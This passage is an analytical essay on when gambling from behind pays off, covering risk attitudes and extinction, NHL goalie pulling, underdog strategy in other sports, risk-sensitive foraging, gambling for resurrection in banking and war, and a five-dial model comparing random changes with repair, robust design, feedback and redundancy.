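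Pettigrew argues that this is a problem even for risk-neutral donors, because anyone who chooses for others should consider those people's attitudes to risk as well as their own. In one example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope, where a fall would badly injure them all. Everyone values the summit and fears injury equally, but three of the eight are cautious enough to want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, although the majority would go on. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* recounts that Buchak goes further, holding that people who make moral choices should be highly risk-avoidant by default, especially when the choice mainly affects future people.

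Pettigrew thinks Buchak's default is too strong, because a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable citizens are cautious enough to object. He would give cautious attitudes extra weight but not a veto. He argues that because most people are risk-averse, even this weaker rule might favour hastening extinction, whatever the donor's own attitude to risk.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, non-identity, and extinction*, reject the conclusion. They dispute that a chooser must take other people's attitudes to risk into account at all. They also argue that the case for doing so is weaker for future people because of the non-identity problem, which arises when a choice affects who will exist as well as how well their lives go. The climbers exist whether or not the leader turns back, but what we do now partly determines which people live in a long future. They also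 suggest that hastening extinction would be wrong even if a good deal of risk aversion is justified.

Pettigrew does not recommend hastening extinction either, and remains undecided about what to conclude. Many readers will take the result as evidence against one of the premises, such as the assumption that a future's value is its total happiness minus its total suffering. But the example also shows a weakness in the advice that cautious people should avoid variance. When carrying on as before could lead to the worst possible result, avoiding variance can mean giving up what caution was supposed to protect, which in this case is humanity's survival.

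## Do those who gamble when behind gain by it?

The threshold formula implies that someone whose average result falls short of a target can improve their chances of reaching it by accepting more spread, even if this lowers the average somewhat. Sport offers the best evidence on whether this works in practice, because the target is clear and the same situation comes up thousands of times.

### Pulling the goalkeeper

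An ice hockey team normally plays with five skaters and a goalkeeper. A coach whose team is losing can replace the goalkeeper with a sixth skater, a move known as pulling the goalie. This makes it easier to score but leaves the team's own net empty.

Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, estimated the effect from the 2015–16 season of the National Hockey League (NHL), the top North American league. These are the chances of a goal in any ten seconds of play:

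| | Trailing team scores | Leading team scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both goalkeepers in place | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| Trailing team has pulled its goalkeeper | 1.97% | 4.30% |

Pulling the goalkeeper triples the trailing team's chance of scoring but makes its opponent 6.6 times as likely to score. On average, the trailing team falls about 0.14 goals further behind for every minute its net is empty.

But the NHL ranks teams by points, and a team that loses in normal time gets none, whatever the score. Conceding another goal therefore does very little harm to a team that is already one behind, while an equaliser helps it a lot. With a minute left, at Asness and Brown's scoring rates, the trailing team has about a 4% chance of scoring the next goal before time runs out if it keeps its goalkeeper on the ice, and about 10% if it pulls him.

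Pulling the goalkeeper helps a team that is behind only late in the game, when running out of time is a greater risk than conceding another goal. If time were unlimited, a team with its goalkeeper in place would score the next goal 50% of the time, and a team with an empty net only 31% of the time. Pulling the goalkeeper makes another goal before the end more likely, but it also makes the opponent more likely to be the one who scores it.

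To find that moment, Asness and Brown worked backwards from the end of the game in ten-second steps, comparing the value of pulling the goalkeeper with the value of waiting. A team one goal down should pull him with 6 minutes 10 seconds left, and a team two down with 13 minutes left. With 6:10 left, a team that never pulls its goalkeeper has about a 19% chance of scoring the next goal. Waiting until the last minute to pull him raises this to 23%, and pulling him at once raises it to 29%.

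Coaches traditionally waited much longer. When down one goal, they usually pulled the goalie with about 70 seconds left, according to the Canadian sports broadcaster TSN (2018).

The exact time is less certain than the advice to act earlier. Most previous studies put the best moment between about 90 seconds and four minutes before the end, partly because they used data from a period when teams scored into empty nets more often. Asness and Brown also treat the scoring rates as constant, but coaches use their best attackers in the final minute, and those players cannot stay on the ice for six minutes. Dave Hakstol, then Seattle's coach, said in The Spokesman-Review's *Here's why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier* (2022) that an earlier pull requires a stronger second group. But even if the extra attacker were 25% less productive, the best time would still be about four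 minutes before the end. It would take a drop of 60% to make the old habit of waiting until one minute before the end about right.

### What happened in real games

Asness and Brown calculate that the best policy earns about four more points over an 82-game season than never pulling the goalkeeper. Every NHL team already pulled its goalkeeper at times, so the gain over what coaches already did must be smaller. The statisticians David Beaudoin and Tim Swartz simulated millions of games and estimated that gain at 1 to 1.5 points a season, according to Urban Affairs' *Is it Time for NHL Coaches to Stop Pulling Their Goalies*. They added that the advantage would disappear if every team did the same.

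Records of real hockey games are consistent with a gain but cannot prove one. Hockey Graphs' *The State of Goalie Pulling in the NHL* (2020) covers seven seasons. In recent seasons, teams that pulled their goalkeeper when one goal down tied or won about 15% of the time. Teams that were two down succeeded about 1% of the time, and teams three down never did. The Spokesman-Review reports that between 2013–14 and March 2021 teams began pulling earlier, on average with 1:37 left instead of 1:13, while the success rate from one goal down rose from 13.5% to 18.1%. But nobody assigned coaches at random to pull early or late, and a team that pulls earlier also has more time left, in which it might have scored anyway.

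Urban Affairs takes a sceptical view, based on 70 Edmonton Oilers games in which one side pulled its goalkeeper. The trailing team tied the score in only four of these games, and the leading team scored into the empty net in 36. Over about 98 minutes with an empty net, the trailing teams scored 9 goals and conceded 37.

A team that is behind with a few minutes left usually loses whatever it does, so this record is better than it looks. Nine goals in 98 minutes is more than twice the roughly four that a team would score at Asness and Brown's normal rate. Most of the 37 goals against only made a defeat larger, which made no difference in the standings. The sample is small and includes teams that were two goals down, but it fits the theory better than the article suggests.

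Results also vary widely between teams. In 2021–22, Minnesota scored 18 goals with an extra attacker and conceded 18, while Seattle scored 5 and conceded 26. Much of this variation may be luck. Hockey Graphs found almost no relationship between a team's scoring rate with an extra attacker in odd-numbered games and its rate in even-numbered ones. A coach can therefore know the odds for the league quite well without knowing whether his own team is better or worse than average.

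Coaches have slowly moved towards the theory. Empty-net goals made up 2.4% of all NHL goals in 2005–06 and 7.0% in the first quarter of the 2024–25 season, according to Daily Faceoff's *The rise of empty net goals is changing the NHL*. Lambert (2026), a former NHL assistant coach, writes in *Coaches Room difficulty of protecting leads* that the data now support pulling the goaltender with two and a half minutes left when one goal down, and with about four to four and a half minutes left when two down. Both are still far later than Asness and Brown recommend.

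One reason coaches wait too long to gamble is that a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one for the team but may be much worse for the coach. A coach who pulls the goalkeeper with ten minutes left and loses 5–0 faces harsh criticism, while one who waits until the last minute and loses 2–1 can blame bad luck. Asness and Brown suggest that coaches gain more from looking competent than from winning in an odd way.

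### Underdogs in other sports

In basketball, a losing team can widen the spread of its score by taking more three-point shots. Skinner illustrates how far behind a team must be for this to help with one that makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its threes. Switching from twos to threes lowers its average score by a tenth but raises the variance by about 90%. Its opponent takes only two-point shots and makes 55% of them.

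Switching entirely to threes helps the team only when its deficit in points exceeds about 0.39 times the number of possessions each side has left. With 20 possessions each, that is about 8 points. If the team is 12 points down, the switch raises its chance of winning from about 1.3% to 1.8%. If the scores are level, the switch lowers that chance from about 38% to 30%, even though the team is the weaker side. A weaker team can therefore lose far more by gambling too soon than it can gain by gambling at the right time.

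Real teams seem to make this mistake. *Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments* (Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann, 2010) studied the 2007–08 NBA season and found that teams took a larger share of their shots as threes when they were behind. This was inefficient in the great majority of cases, and it raised the chance of winning only for teams that were far behind. The study is observational, so some of the difference may come from whatever had put those teams behind, and three-point shooting has changed greatly since then. But the pattern fits Skinner's arithmetic for teams that score fewer points on average when they take more threes.

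Skinner's American football example has a similar structure. A team can choose a 3-yard run that works 90% of the time, a 10-yard pass that works 25% of the time, or a 50-yard pass that works 2% of the time. On average, the run gains the most ground and the 50-yard pass by far the least. With ten plays left, the team should mostly run if it needs fewer than about 28 yards, throw the 10-yard pass if it needs up to about 49, and try the 50-yard pass only if it needs more. A team slightly behind schedule therefore needs only slightly more risk, and the riskiest option is best only when the team is far behind.

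An underdog can also make the result less certain without taking wild shots, by shortening the game so that the better team has less time to pull ahead. Skinner finds that a weaker basketball team may benefit from using up the clock even when it is slightly behind, provided that plenty of time remains and playing slowly does not make its shooting worse.

All these examples assume that each play succeeds or fails independently, and the simplest ones also assume that a play works equally well however often the team uses it. But defenders adjust, so a team that shoots only threes will probably make a smaller share of them. It should mix its plays unless it has very little time.

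Competitors do not always take more risk as they fall further behind. Weightlifters must announce the weight they will attempt before each lift, which makes their risk-taking easy to measure. *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments* reports that athletes take more risk as their rank falls to sixth place, but attempt safer lifts at ranks below that. Those near the bottom may be protecting a respectable result rather than trying for a medal, in which case a medal is no longer the threshold they are trying to reach.

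### Hungry birds

In winter, a small bird that has not eaten enough by dusk may starve before morning. Suppose a bird has time for ten more feeds and can visit either a place that always has two seeds or one that has four seeds or none with equal probability. If it needs 24 seeds, the steady place gives it only 20, so it dies. The variable place provides enough if at least six of the ten visits succeed, which happens 38% of the time. If the bird needs only 18 seeds, the steady place always provides enough, while the variable place does so 62% of the time.

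Under what biologists call the energy-budget rule, an animal choosing between two food sources with the same average yield should take the steady one if that average is enough to survive on, and the variable one if it is not.

In *An Empirical Demonstration of Risk-Sensitive Foraging Preferences* (1980), Thomas Caraco, Steven Martindale and Thomas Whittam tested the idea on yellow-eyed juncos, a small sparrow. The birds chose between a fixed number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. They tended to prefer the fixed number when the feeding schedule more than covered their daily needs, and the variable number when it fell short. In a later experiment, Caraco and other colleagues changed the birds' needs by changing the temperature. The juncos favoured the fixed option at 19 °C and the variable one at 1 °C, when they had to burn more energy to keep warm.

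Studies of other animals have given the rule much less support. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996), in *Risky Theories*, reviewed 59 studies and found that when the amount of food varies, animals most often avoid risk and are sometimes indifferent to it. Only some of the studies found that preference depended on how well fed the animal was. Kacelnik and El Mouden (2013) found that most studies had failed to show the predicted switch, even though journals had probably been readier to publish successes. They also found that the share of failures had grown over time.

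Kacelnik and El Mouden also concluded that nobody should have expected the early experiments to support the rule, mainly because the rule assumes the animals know all the probabilities. A real bird has to learn them from a limited number of visits. It may also judge amounts by their ratio, as Weber's law describes, so that going from two seeds to four seems a smaller change than going from two to none. Such a bird could prefer the steady option whether or not it was starving.

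The experiments measured what animals choose, but not whether gambling kept any of them alive. The arithmetic of the ten feeds is still correct, but a starving bird can use it only if it knows that the variable place yields seeds half the time. If that place instead yields four seeds on one visit in five, the bird's chance of getting 24 seeds falls from 38% to under 1%.

### Gambling for resurrection

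Economists say a failing institution is "gambling for resurrection" when it takes large risks in the hope of surviving, and someone else would bear most of the loss if it failed. Their standard example is the American savings and loan institutions (thrifts) of the 1980s.

Thrifts took deposits and lent most of the money as long-term home mortgages at fixed interest rates. When market rates rose steeply around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and hundreds became insolvent, owing more than their assets were worth. The federal insurance fund lacked the money to close them all, so regulators let many stay open. New laws also gave thrifts more freedom to make risky investments, including loans on commercial property.

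The owners of an insolvent thrift had little left to lose. If a risky property loan paid off, they might recover their investment, and if it failed, the insurance fund would repay the depositors. Limited liability gives any company's owners a similar incentive, but ordinary lenders can respond by charging more or refusing to lend. Insured depositors had no reason to do either, so a reckless thrift could attract more of their money by offering a slightly higher rate.

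More than a thousand thrifts failed between 1986 and 1995. *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Curry and Shibut, 2000) puts the total cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. The thrift industry, including institutions that had been careful, paid the rest. Insured depositors got their money back, and some owners and managers drew dividends and salaries for years from thrifts that were already insolvent.

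Part of this loss existed before the gambling began, and fraud and a collapse in property prices added to it. Some insolvent thrifts recovered when interest rates fell, so keeping one open was not always a mistake.

George Downs and David Rocke (1994) applied the same reasoning to war in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. Citizens cannot easily tell whether a war is going badly because of poor decisions or bad luck, so they may remove any leader who loses. A leader who expects to lose office if the war ends now has a reason to continue or escalate it, even when this is a bad bet for the country. A further defeat would leave the leader little worse off, and a victory might save his position. The threat of removal is meant to discourage reckless wars, but it can prolong a war that is already going badly.

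Their argument is a mathematical model that is hard to test because outsiders rarely know what a leader expected. Germany in the First World War is a plausible case. Hein Goemans argues in *War and Punishment* (2000) that German leaders feared losing power even after a moderate defeat, and so had little reason to accept a compromise peace. In early 1917 they let submarines sink merchant ships around Britain without warning, although this was likely to bring the United States into the war. The naval staff had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to seek peace within five months.

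Over the first six months the submarines sank roughly that much, but Britain kept fighting, and the United States entered the war in April. In spring 1918 the German army launched a huge offensive in France, hoping to win before American troops arrived in large numbers. The army gained ground but suffered hundreds of thousands of casualties, and Germany accepted an armistice in November. Soldiers and civilians on both sides bore the losses from the gamble, while the Kaiser went into comfortable exile in the Netherlands and Erich Ludendorff, the general behind the offensive, was back in German politics within a few years.

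This does not prove that the leaders knowingly made a bad bet for their country. They may have believed the navy's figures, and outsiders cannot easily tell an overconfident leader from one who is gambling to keep his job.

### Why hockey is a good place to gamble

The odds are unusually clear in hockey, where Asness and Brown had data from 2,206 minutes of empty-net play in a single season. The German navy also had a precise figure and achieved the sinkings it promised, but it had no earlier cases from which to predict Britain's response.

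Hockey's threshold is also real, because under the rules a team that loses by one goal gets the same result as a team that loses by five. No such rule made a compromise peace as bad for Germany as total defeat, so if there was a threshold, it applied to the leaders' careers rather than to the country.

The same rule limits the loss for the team that takes the risk. The owners of an insolvent thrift also had a limited loss, but only because the insurance fund bore the rest. Even an investor who gambles with his own money is in a worse position than a hockey team because, as Asness and Brown point out, a team starts its next game at 0–0, while an investor who loses 5% this quarter has 5% less money from then on.

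These advantages do not make every gamble from behind a good one. NBA teams had good statistics, a real threshold and a limited loss, but most of their extra three-point shots did not help, because the teams were not far enough behind to justify lowering their average score. Generalising from the disasters is also risky. Thrifts and losing armies became famous examples because they failed so badly, and a leader whose gamble succeeds is more likely to be remembered as bold than as lucky.

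Hockey also differs from banking and war in how little the gamble disturbs the rest of the system, which matters most for finely tuned outcomes. Pulling the goalkeeper changes one position on the ice but not the players' skills or the team's training, and the goalkeeper can return as soon as his team equalises. The submarine campaign changed which countries Germany was fighting, and the 1918 offensive used up many of the troops it would have needed to defend itself afterwards. A gamble that can damage the parts of a system that still work needs a higher chance of success to be worth taking.

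## If a finely tuned outcome is failing, is it better to gamble or to repair?

The size of the increase depends on how far the system is from working, and whether to gamble depends on the owner's other options. A simple model can express the fragility argument and the case for gambling in one formula, and compare gambling with repair. The model's numbers are illustrative.

### One formula for both arguments

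Suppose an outcome depends on n parameters, each with the same tolerance w. Let D be the total miss, which is the distance to the best point, and let the best possible outcome have a value of 1. The value curve is

value = exp(−D²/2w²)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If only one parameter is off, the value is 0.61 for a miss of w, 0.14 for a miss of 2w and 0.01 for a miss of 3w. If several are off, these factors multiply. Fisher's model often uses this bell-shaped curve. *Adaptive mutation of biochemical reaction constants* (2007) starts from a more general version, in which some directions matter more than others, and derives many of its results for the special case of equal tolerances.

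Now suppose the owner makes one irrevocable random change, which moves every parameter by a separate amount. The amounts follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For a single parameter with miss m, the average value after the change is

√(w²/(w² + σ²)) × exp(−m²/(2(w² + σ²)))

The same expression appears in Tufto (2015), in *Genetic evolution, plasticity and bet-hedging as adaptive responses*, as the average fitness of a population whose members vary around some trait value. Because the parameters move independently, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

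expected value = (1 + σ²/w²)^(−n/2) × exp(−D²/(2(w² + σ²)))

The first factor lowers the expected value whatever the starting point. The second factor is the original value curve with w² + σ² in place of w², so the random change acts like a wider tolerance. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) describes the same trade-off in organisms, where random variation in a trait makes the fitness landscape flatter and its peaks lower.

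To find when the trade is worth making, we can ask how the logarithm of the expected value responds to a small increase in σ². The rate of change is

(D²/(w² + σ²) − n) / (2(w² + σ²))

With no spread yet, this is positive only if D²/n is greater than w². A small random change therefore raises the expected value only if the typical miss, D/√n, is greater than the tolerance. If it is, more spread keeps helping until w² + σ² equals D²/n, so the best spread is

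σ² = D²/n − w²

Tufto finds the one-parameter version of this rule. Selection favours more variation when the miss is large enough to put the population on the convex part of its fitness curve, where spread raises average fitness by Jensen's inequality. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) describes a related rule for lineages whose best trait value changes from one generation to the next. Variation among the offspring is favoured once the variance of the best value exceeds the squared width of the fitness curve. The ideal amount of variation is then the difference between the two, which is the formula above with the variance of the target in place of the squared miss. But a lineage has an advantage over the machine's owner because it can spread its offspring over many trait values at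 once, while the owner gets a single draw.

### Five dials, working and failing

For the machine with five dials, the formula gives these expected values:

| Spread of the change | Typical miss 0.5w | Typical miss w | Typical miss 2w |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.535 | 0.082 | 0.000045 |
| 0.5w | 0.35 | 0.077 | 0.00019 |
| w | 0.13 | 0.051 | 0.0012 |
| 1.73w | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.0026 |
| 3w | 0.0030 | 0.0025 | 0.0012 |

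The machine in the first column is in fair condition. A change of spread w cuts its expected value from 0.535 to 0.13 and improves the machine only about 4% of the time. The machine in the second column is exactly at the break-even point, where any random change still lowers the expected value. The machine in the third column is nearly worthless. Its best spread is 1.73w, which raises its expected value about 56-fold, to 0.0026.

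Even then, only about one change in five helps. Suppose a perfect machine would earn $1 million a year and the failing one earns $45. After the best gamble, the median result is about ten cents a year, but the average is about $2,600. More than half of that average comes from the luckiest 0.6% of changes, which each leave the machine earning over $100,000. The other changes do little harm because the owner has only $45 to lose. With the machine in fair condition, which earns $535,000, the owner would gain much less from the same lucky results and lose far more from the failures.

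A 56-fold gain still leaves the machine with about a quarter of 1% of its potential. This is a general feature of the model. At the break-even point the value is exp(−n/2), which is 0.082 for five parameters. A machine that is worth more than this loses from any random change of this kind. A machine that is worth less can gain, but even the best gamble leaves its expected value below 0.082. The limit falls quickly as parameters are added:

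| Parameters | Value at the break-even point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | 0.000045 |

A random change can be reasonable for a system with one important parameter while the system still has more than half its potential value, but a system with 20 must have lost practically all of its value first. The relevant number is the effective dimension, which is the number of important directions, so someone who counts every parameter when only a few directions are important will be too reluctant to gamble.

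### The same pattern in yeast

Duveau, Hodgins-Davis and colleagues (2018), in *Fitness effects of altering gene expression noise in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, tested the effect of spread in living cells. Genetically identical yeast cells in the same surroundings make different amounts of a given protein, a variation biologists call expression noise. The team altered the DNA that controls one gene, so that some strains had the same average activity but different amounts of noise. The normal level of activity was already close to the best, and none of 42 altered versions grew significantly better.

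The team then grew noisy and less noisy strains together in five matched pairs. In three pairs the gene's average activity was far too low, at 12%, 19% and 59% of normal, and the noisier strain grew faster. In the other two pairs the average was 93% and 102% of normal, and the noisier strain's fitness was about 0.1% lower.

The formula predicts this switch, but yeast can also benefit from noise in a second way. Tănase-Nicola and ten Wolde (2008), in *Regulatory Control and the Costs and Benefits of Biochemical Noise*, had calculated that fluctuations far from the best protein level can speed up a population's growth even when a cell's growth rate depends linearly on that level. Duveau and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated a linear relationship. Cells with favorable protein levels divide faster and soon outnumber the rest, so the population partly retains those levels.

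The experiment also allows a rough comparison of gambling with repair. Changing the noise (the gamble) generally affected fitness much less than changing the average (the repair). Deleting the gene reduced the yeast's fitness by 6.1%, which suggests roughly how much a strain with almost no activity could gain from correcting the average.

### What a repair is worth

Suppose each of the five dials on the failing machine is off by exactly 2w. The model gives these results:

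| Action | Value |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.000045 |
| Correct one dial | 0.00034 |
| Correct two dials | 0.0025 |
| Gamble on all five dials, with the best spread | 0.0026 on average |
| Correct two dials and gamble on the other three | 0.028 on average |
| Double every tolerance | 0.082 |
| Correct four dials | 0.14 |

Correcting two of the five dials is worth almost exactly as much as the best gamble, and the result is certain, so an owner who can diagnose two faults gains nothing on average by gambling. Correcting three is worth much more, at 0.018. The gamble's only advantage is that it requires no diagnosis.

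Repairs and gambles also work well together. Correcting a dial multiplies the machine's value by 7.4, and gambling on a dial multiplies the expected value by 2.2. An owner who corrects two dials and gambles on the rest does about 11 times as well as one who only corrects or only gambles. But this works only if the gamble leaves the corrected dials alone. If the owner corrects two dials and then randomly changes all five, the expected value is at most 0.009, a third of what it would be if only the other three were changed.

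Because the factors multiply, the first repairs seem to achieve little. Correcting the first dial adds 0.0003 to the machine's value, while correcting the fifth adds 0.86. An owner who judged the repairs by their early results might well give up and gamble.

The comparison changes if the owner needs to reach a threshold. Suppose a contract requires half of the machine's maximum output. Correcting two dials would leave output far short of that, while gambling has about a one in 3,500 chance of reaching it. If the owner can correct four dials before gambling on the last one, the chance rises to 28%. Repair can therefore be worth doing even when the owner must still gamble to reach the threshold.

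Doubling every tolerance does much better than the gamble. The best gamble has a spread of 1.73w, which makes w² + σ² equal to 4w², the square of a doubled tolerance. The second factor in the formula is therefore the same for both options. The first factor, which is 1/32 in this case, applies only to the gamble.

However, a design with wide tolerances may have a lower peak. In *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) find that a broad class of networks cannot maximize both performance and robustness to changes in their parameters. In the five-dial model, a machine in fair condition benefits from doubled tolerances only if the new design keeps at least 63% of the old maximum value. For the failing machine, the new design would be better than the gamble even if the new maximum were only 4% of the old one. An owner whose machine is failing should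 therefore be much more willing to give up peak performance for tolerance.

### Robust design

Engineers have several ways to widen a system's tolerance without making any part more precise. The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi developed one of them, robust design, after the Second World War. In a well-known case from the 1950s, a Japanese tile manufacturer had a kiln that heated tiles unevenly, so they came out in different sizes. A better kiln would have been expensive, so the company raised the lime content of its clay from 1% to 5%, which made the tiles' size much less sensitive to temperature.

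The method separates the settings designers can choose from the disturbances nobody will control in use. Engineers try different combinations of settings and expose each one to the same range of disturbances. They look for settings at which the disturbances have little effect, then use another setting to bring the average result to its target.

This works because the effect of a disturbance often depends on where the system is operating. Suppose a machine's output is x/(1 + x), where x is the strength of a spring that can vary by 10% either way. At x = 1 the output is 0.5 and varies by about 5% either way. At x = 9 the output is 0.9 and varies by about 1%, because the curve is flatter there. If a gear can then scale the output back down to 0.5, the owner gets the original output with a fifth of the variation, without more precise springs.

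George Box and other statisticians accepted Taguchi's aim but criticised his statistical methods, partly because the experiments could be inefficient. The approach also depends on finding a setting that changes how much the other parameters matter. The five-dial model has no such setting, because the tolerance is the same everywhere.

### Feedback

Another way to make precise settings unnecessary is to measure the result and correct it. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, studied how the bacterium *E. coli* does this when it searches for food. The bacterium swims in smooth runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new random direction. When it senses more food, it tumbles less often, which keeps it moving the right way. If the food then stays at the new level, its tumbling rate returns to normal. This return, which biologists call adaptation, lets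 the bacterium respond to the next change.

Earlier models could produce adaptation only with finely tuned parameters. Barkai and Leibler found a mechanism that does not need them. In a simplified version, receptors on the cell's surface control how often it tumbles. One enzyme attaches small chemical groups to the receptors at a constant rate, R, and the groups make the receptors more active. A second enzyme removes the groups, but only from receptors that are already active, so it works faster when activity is high. If A is the activity, the number of groups changes at the rate

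R − B × A/(K + A)

where B is the second enzyme's top speed and K is a constant. The two enzymes balance when

A = K × R/(B − R)

The level of food is not in this formula. A rise in food lowers activity at first, which slows the second enzyme. The groups then build up until activity returns to its original level.

Barkai and Leibler tested a fuller model with nine reaction rates and three enzyme concentrations. They randomly doubled or halved all twelve parameters at once, and over 80% of the altered versions still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. If adaptation had required twelve independent parameters to be right, each would have needed a 98% chance of still being right after the change.

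The feedback ensures only that the cell's activity returns to its normal level after every change in food. That level, and the time it takes to get there, can be very different in an altered cell. If B is three times R, the activity settles at K/2, but if B is only 1.5 times R, it settles at 2K, four times as high. Alon, Surette and colleagues confirmed both parts of this prediction in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* (1999) by varying protein concentrations in real bacteria. Adaptation stayed precise, while the normal rate of tumbling and the time to adapt varied strongly.

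The owner of the five-dial machine could use feedback by adding a sensor that measures output and turns one dial to correct it. Errors in the other dials would then matter less. But the sensor would have to be accurate, because a faulty one would steadily push the machine towards the wrong result.

### Redundancy

A system can also survive bad parts if it has several copies of them. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a reliable computer from parts that sometimes make mistakes. One answer was to run three copies and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

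3η² − 2η³

Copies that are wrong 10% of the time therefore give a wrong majority only 2.8% of the time. But the part that counts the votes can also fail. If it makes a mistake 1% of the time, the overall error rate is 3.7%. If it makes a mistake at least one time in six, repeated voting cannot control the errors, and the chance that the final answer is right approaches 50%.

The benefit of extra copies depends heavily on which parts the owner copies. The fitter who gets each dial right with probability 0.8 gets the whole machine working with probability 0.33. If the machine has three copies of every dial and follows the majority, and the voting is perfect, each dial is effectively right with probability 0.90 and the machine works with probability 0.58. If the owner instead builds three whole machines and follows the majority, the chance of a good result falls to 0.25, because each machine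 is more likely to be wrong than right and a majority vote makes the more likely result even more likely. Extra copies of a failing system help only if someone can tell which copy works. One good machine out of three is then enough, and the chance of having at least one is 0.70.

Redundancy can require many copies. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, built from parts that failed in 0.5% of operations. It was to run for eight hours between errors. The design needed about 14,000 copies of every line, which he thought impractical with the technology of the time.

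The errors must also be independent. Three fitters who set their dials from the same wrong diagram will all make the same mistakes, which a vote among them will not correct. Von Neumann's design repeatedly shuffled the lines because errors that stayed together could build up.

### Protection against the wrong disturbance

All these methods require some idea of what might go wrong. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle argue that a system designed to withstand expected disturbances can become extremely sensitive to others. Their main example is a model of a forest on a square grid. A forester decides which squares to plant, then a spark lands somewhere and burns every tree connected to the one it hits. Sparks are more common in some places than in others, and the forester wants as many trees as possible to survive.

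The best layouts use empty squares as firebreaks. These divide the forest into small patches where sparks are common and large ones where sparks are rare, because each firebreak takes up space that could hold trees. On a grid of 32 by 32 squares, such a layout can leave trees on more than 90% of the squares after an average fire.

However, a single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire spread to the next patch. If sparks begin to land evenly over the whole forest, many will hit the large patches the forester left undivided, and large fires will become more common than small ones. Neither change would make much difference in a randomly planted forest, but such a forest yields far less at high densities.

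In some cases a designer can remove much of this danger with little loss in average performance. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, replaced the forester's goal of the highest average yield with one that gives extra weight to large losses. On a larger grid, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.888, and fires that destroyed the whole forest disappeared. They also expected the new layout to cope better with mistakes in the firebreaks and unexpected sparks, because its largest patches were smaller. They warned that the loss in average performance could be larger in other systems.

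The five-dial model shows how a repair can fail in this way. Suppose the owner of the failing machine doubles the tolerance of four dials, but the new parts halve the tolerance of the fifth. If every dial is still off by the same amount, the machine's value is still 0.000045. A repair that only moves the weakness can look like a success if the owner tests just the four improved dials.

Parts added for protection can also introduce weaknesses, as can happen with the sensor in a feedback loop or the part that counts votes. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, argue that most of the complexity in complex biological and technological systems comes from the need for robustness, and that this complexity can create new fragility. The modeled value of a wider tolerance is therefore an upper limit unless the owner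 has checked what else the new design changes.

### Where the model misleads

The break-even rule compares the typical miss with a single tolerance, but real parameters differ in how much precision they need. Suppose four of five dials are each off by 2w, while the fifth is set exactly right and has a tolerance of only w/20. The machine is nearly worthless and its typical miss is 1.8w, so under the rule the owner should gamble. But applying the same spread to all five dials, however small or large, would not raise the expected value, because even a small change would almost certainly ruin the fifth dial's setting. If the owner leaves that dial alone and gambles on the other four, the expected value rises 25-fold.

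The bell-shaped curve may also be wrong for a failing system. *Novel models of trait evolution via an expansion of Lande's fitness function* (2026) notes that the biologist Russell Lande chose it because any smooth curve with a peak looks much like a bell curve near the best point. But random changes are worth making only far from the best point, where this reason no longer applies. Suppose each dial multiplies the machine's value by 1/(1 + miss²/w²), which falls much more slowly than the bell curve. A machine with every dial off by 2w is then worth 0.00032. If the random changes also come from a distribution with long tails, the best gamble triples that value. The large gain from gambling in the original model therefore depends heavily on how close to zero the bell curve puts a failing machine's value.

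The model also assumes that no outcome is worth less than zero. *Wanted* (Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues, 2026) uses a curve with no floor, on which fitness keeps falling with the square of the distance from the optimum. On that curve, as on the logarithmic scale in Fisher's model, random variation does the same average harm at any distance, so being far from the optimum is never a reason to gamble. Even when there is a floor, a gamble can be a mistake if the floor is below zero. The best gamble on the failing machine raises its expected value by only about 0.0025, so if the change could also cause a fire that lost as much as a perfect machine is worth, the gamble would be a mistake whenever the chance of a fire was more than about one in 400.

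Finally, the owner in the model knows nothing about how to improve the machine. Turning every dial a quarter of the way towards its mark would give a value of 0.0036, more than the best blind gamble. An owner who knows that each dial is off by 2w, but not in which direction, could guess the direction and turn each one by 2w. All five guesses would be right one time in 32, for an expected value of 0.031, about 12 times that of the best normal gamble. If each guess had a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, the expected value would be 0.17.

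## What changes when a bad result can be undone?

In the five-dial model, the owner makes one random change and must keep the result. In practice, people can often test a change and go back to the old settings if it makes things worse, which makes variance a benefit.

Suppose a machine makes 40 units a day, and a random change would bring its output to 35 on average, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. An owner who has to keep the result loses 5 units a day on average, but one who can restore the old settings gets either the new output or 40, whichever is higher, and gains 0.4 units a day on average. If the standard deviation is 10, the average loss without the option to restore is still 5, but the average gain with it rises to 2.

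Jensen's inequality applies again because the value curve is flat up to 40 and then rises, which makes it convex. The owners of an indebted company face a similar curve, but their gain from variance comes partly from the creditors. Here, returning to the old settings limits the loss to what was spent on the test.

### Keeping the best of several tries

An owner who can test several changes gains more. If the results are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of them is on average this far above the mean:

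| Number of tries | Average of the best result |
|---|---|
| 1 | at the mean |
| 2 | 0.56σ above |
| 10 | 1.54σ above |
| 100 | 2.51σ above |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ above |

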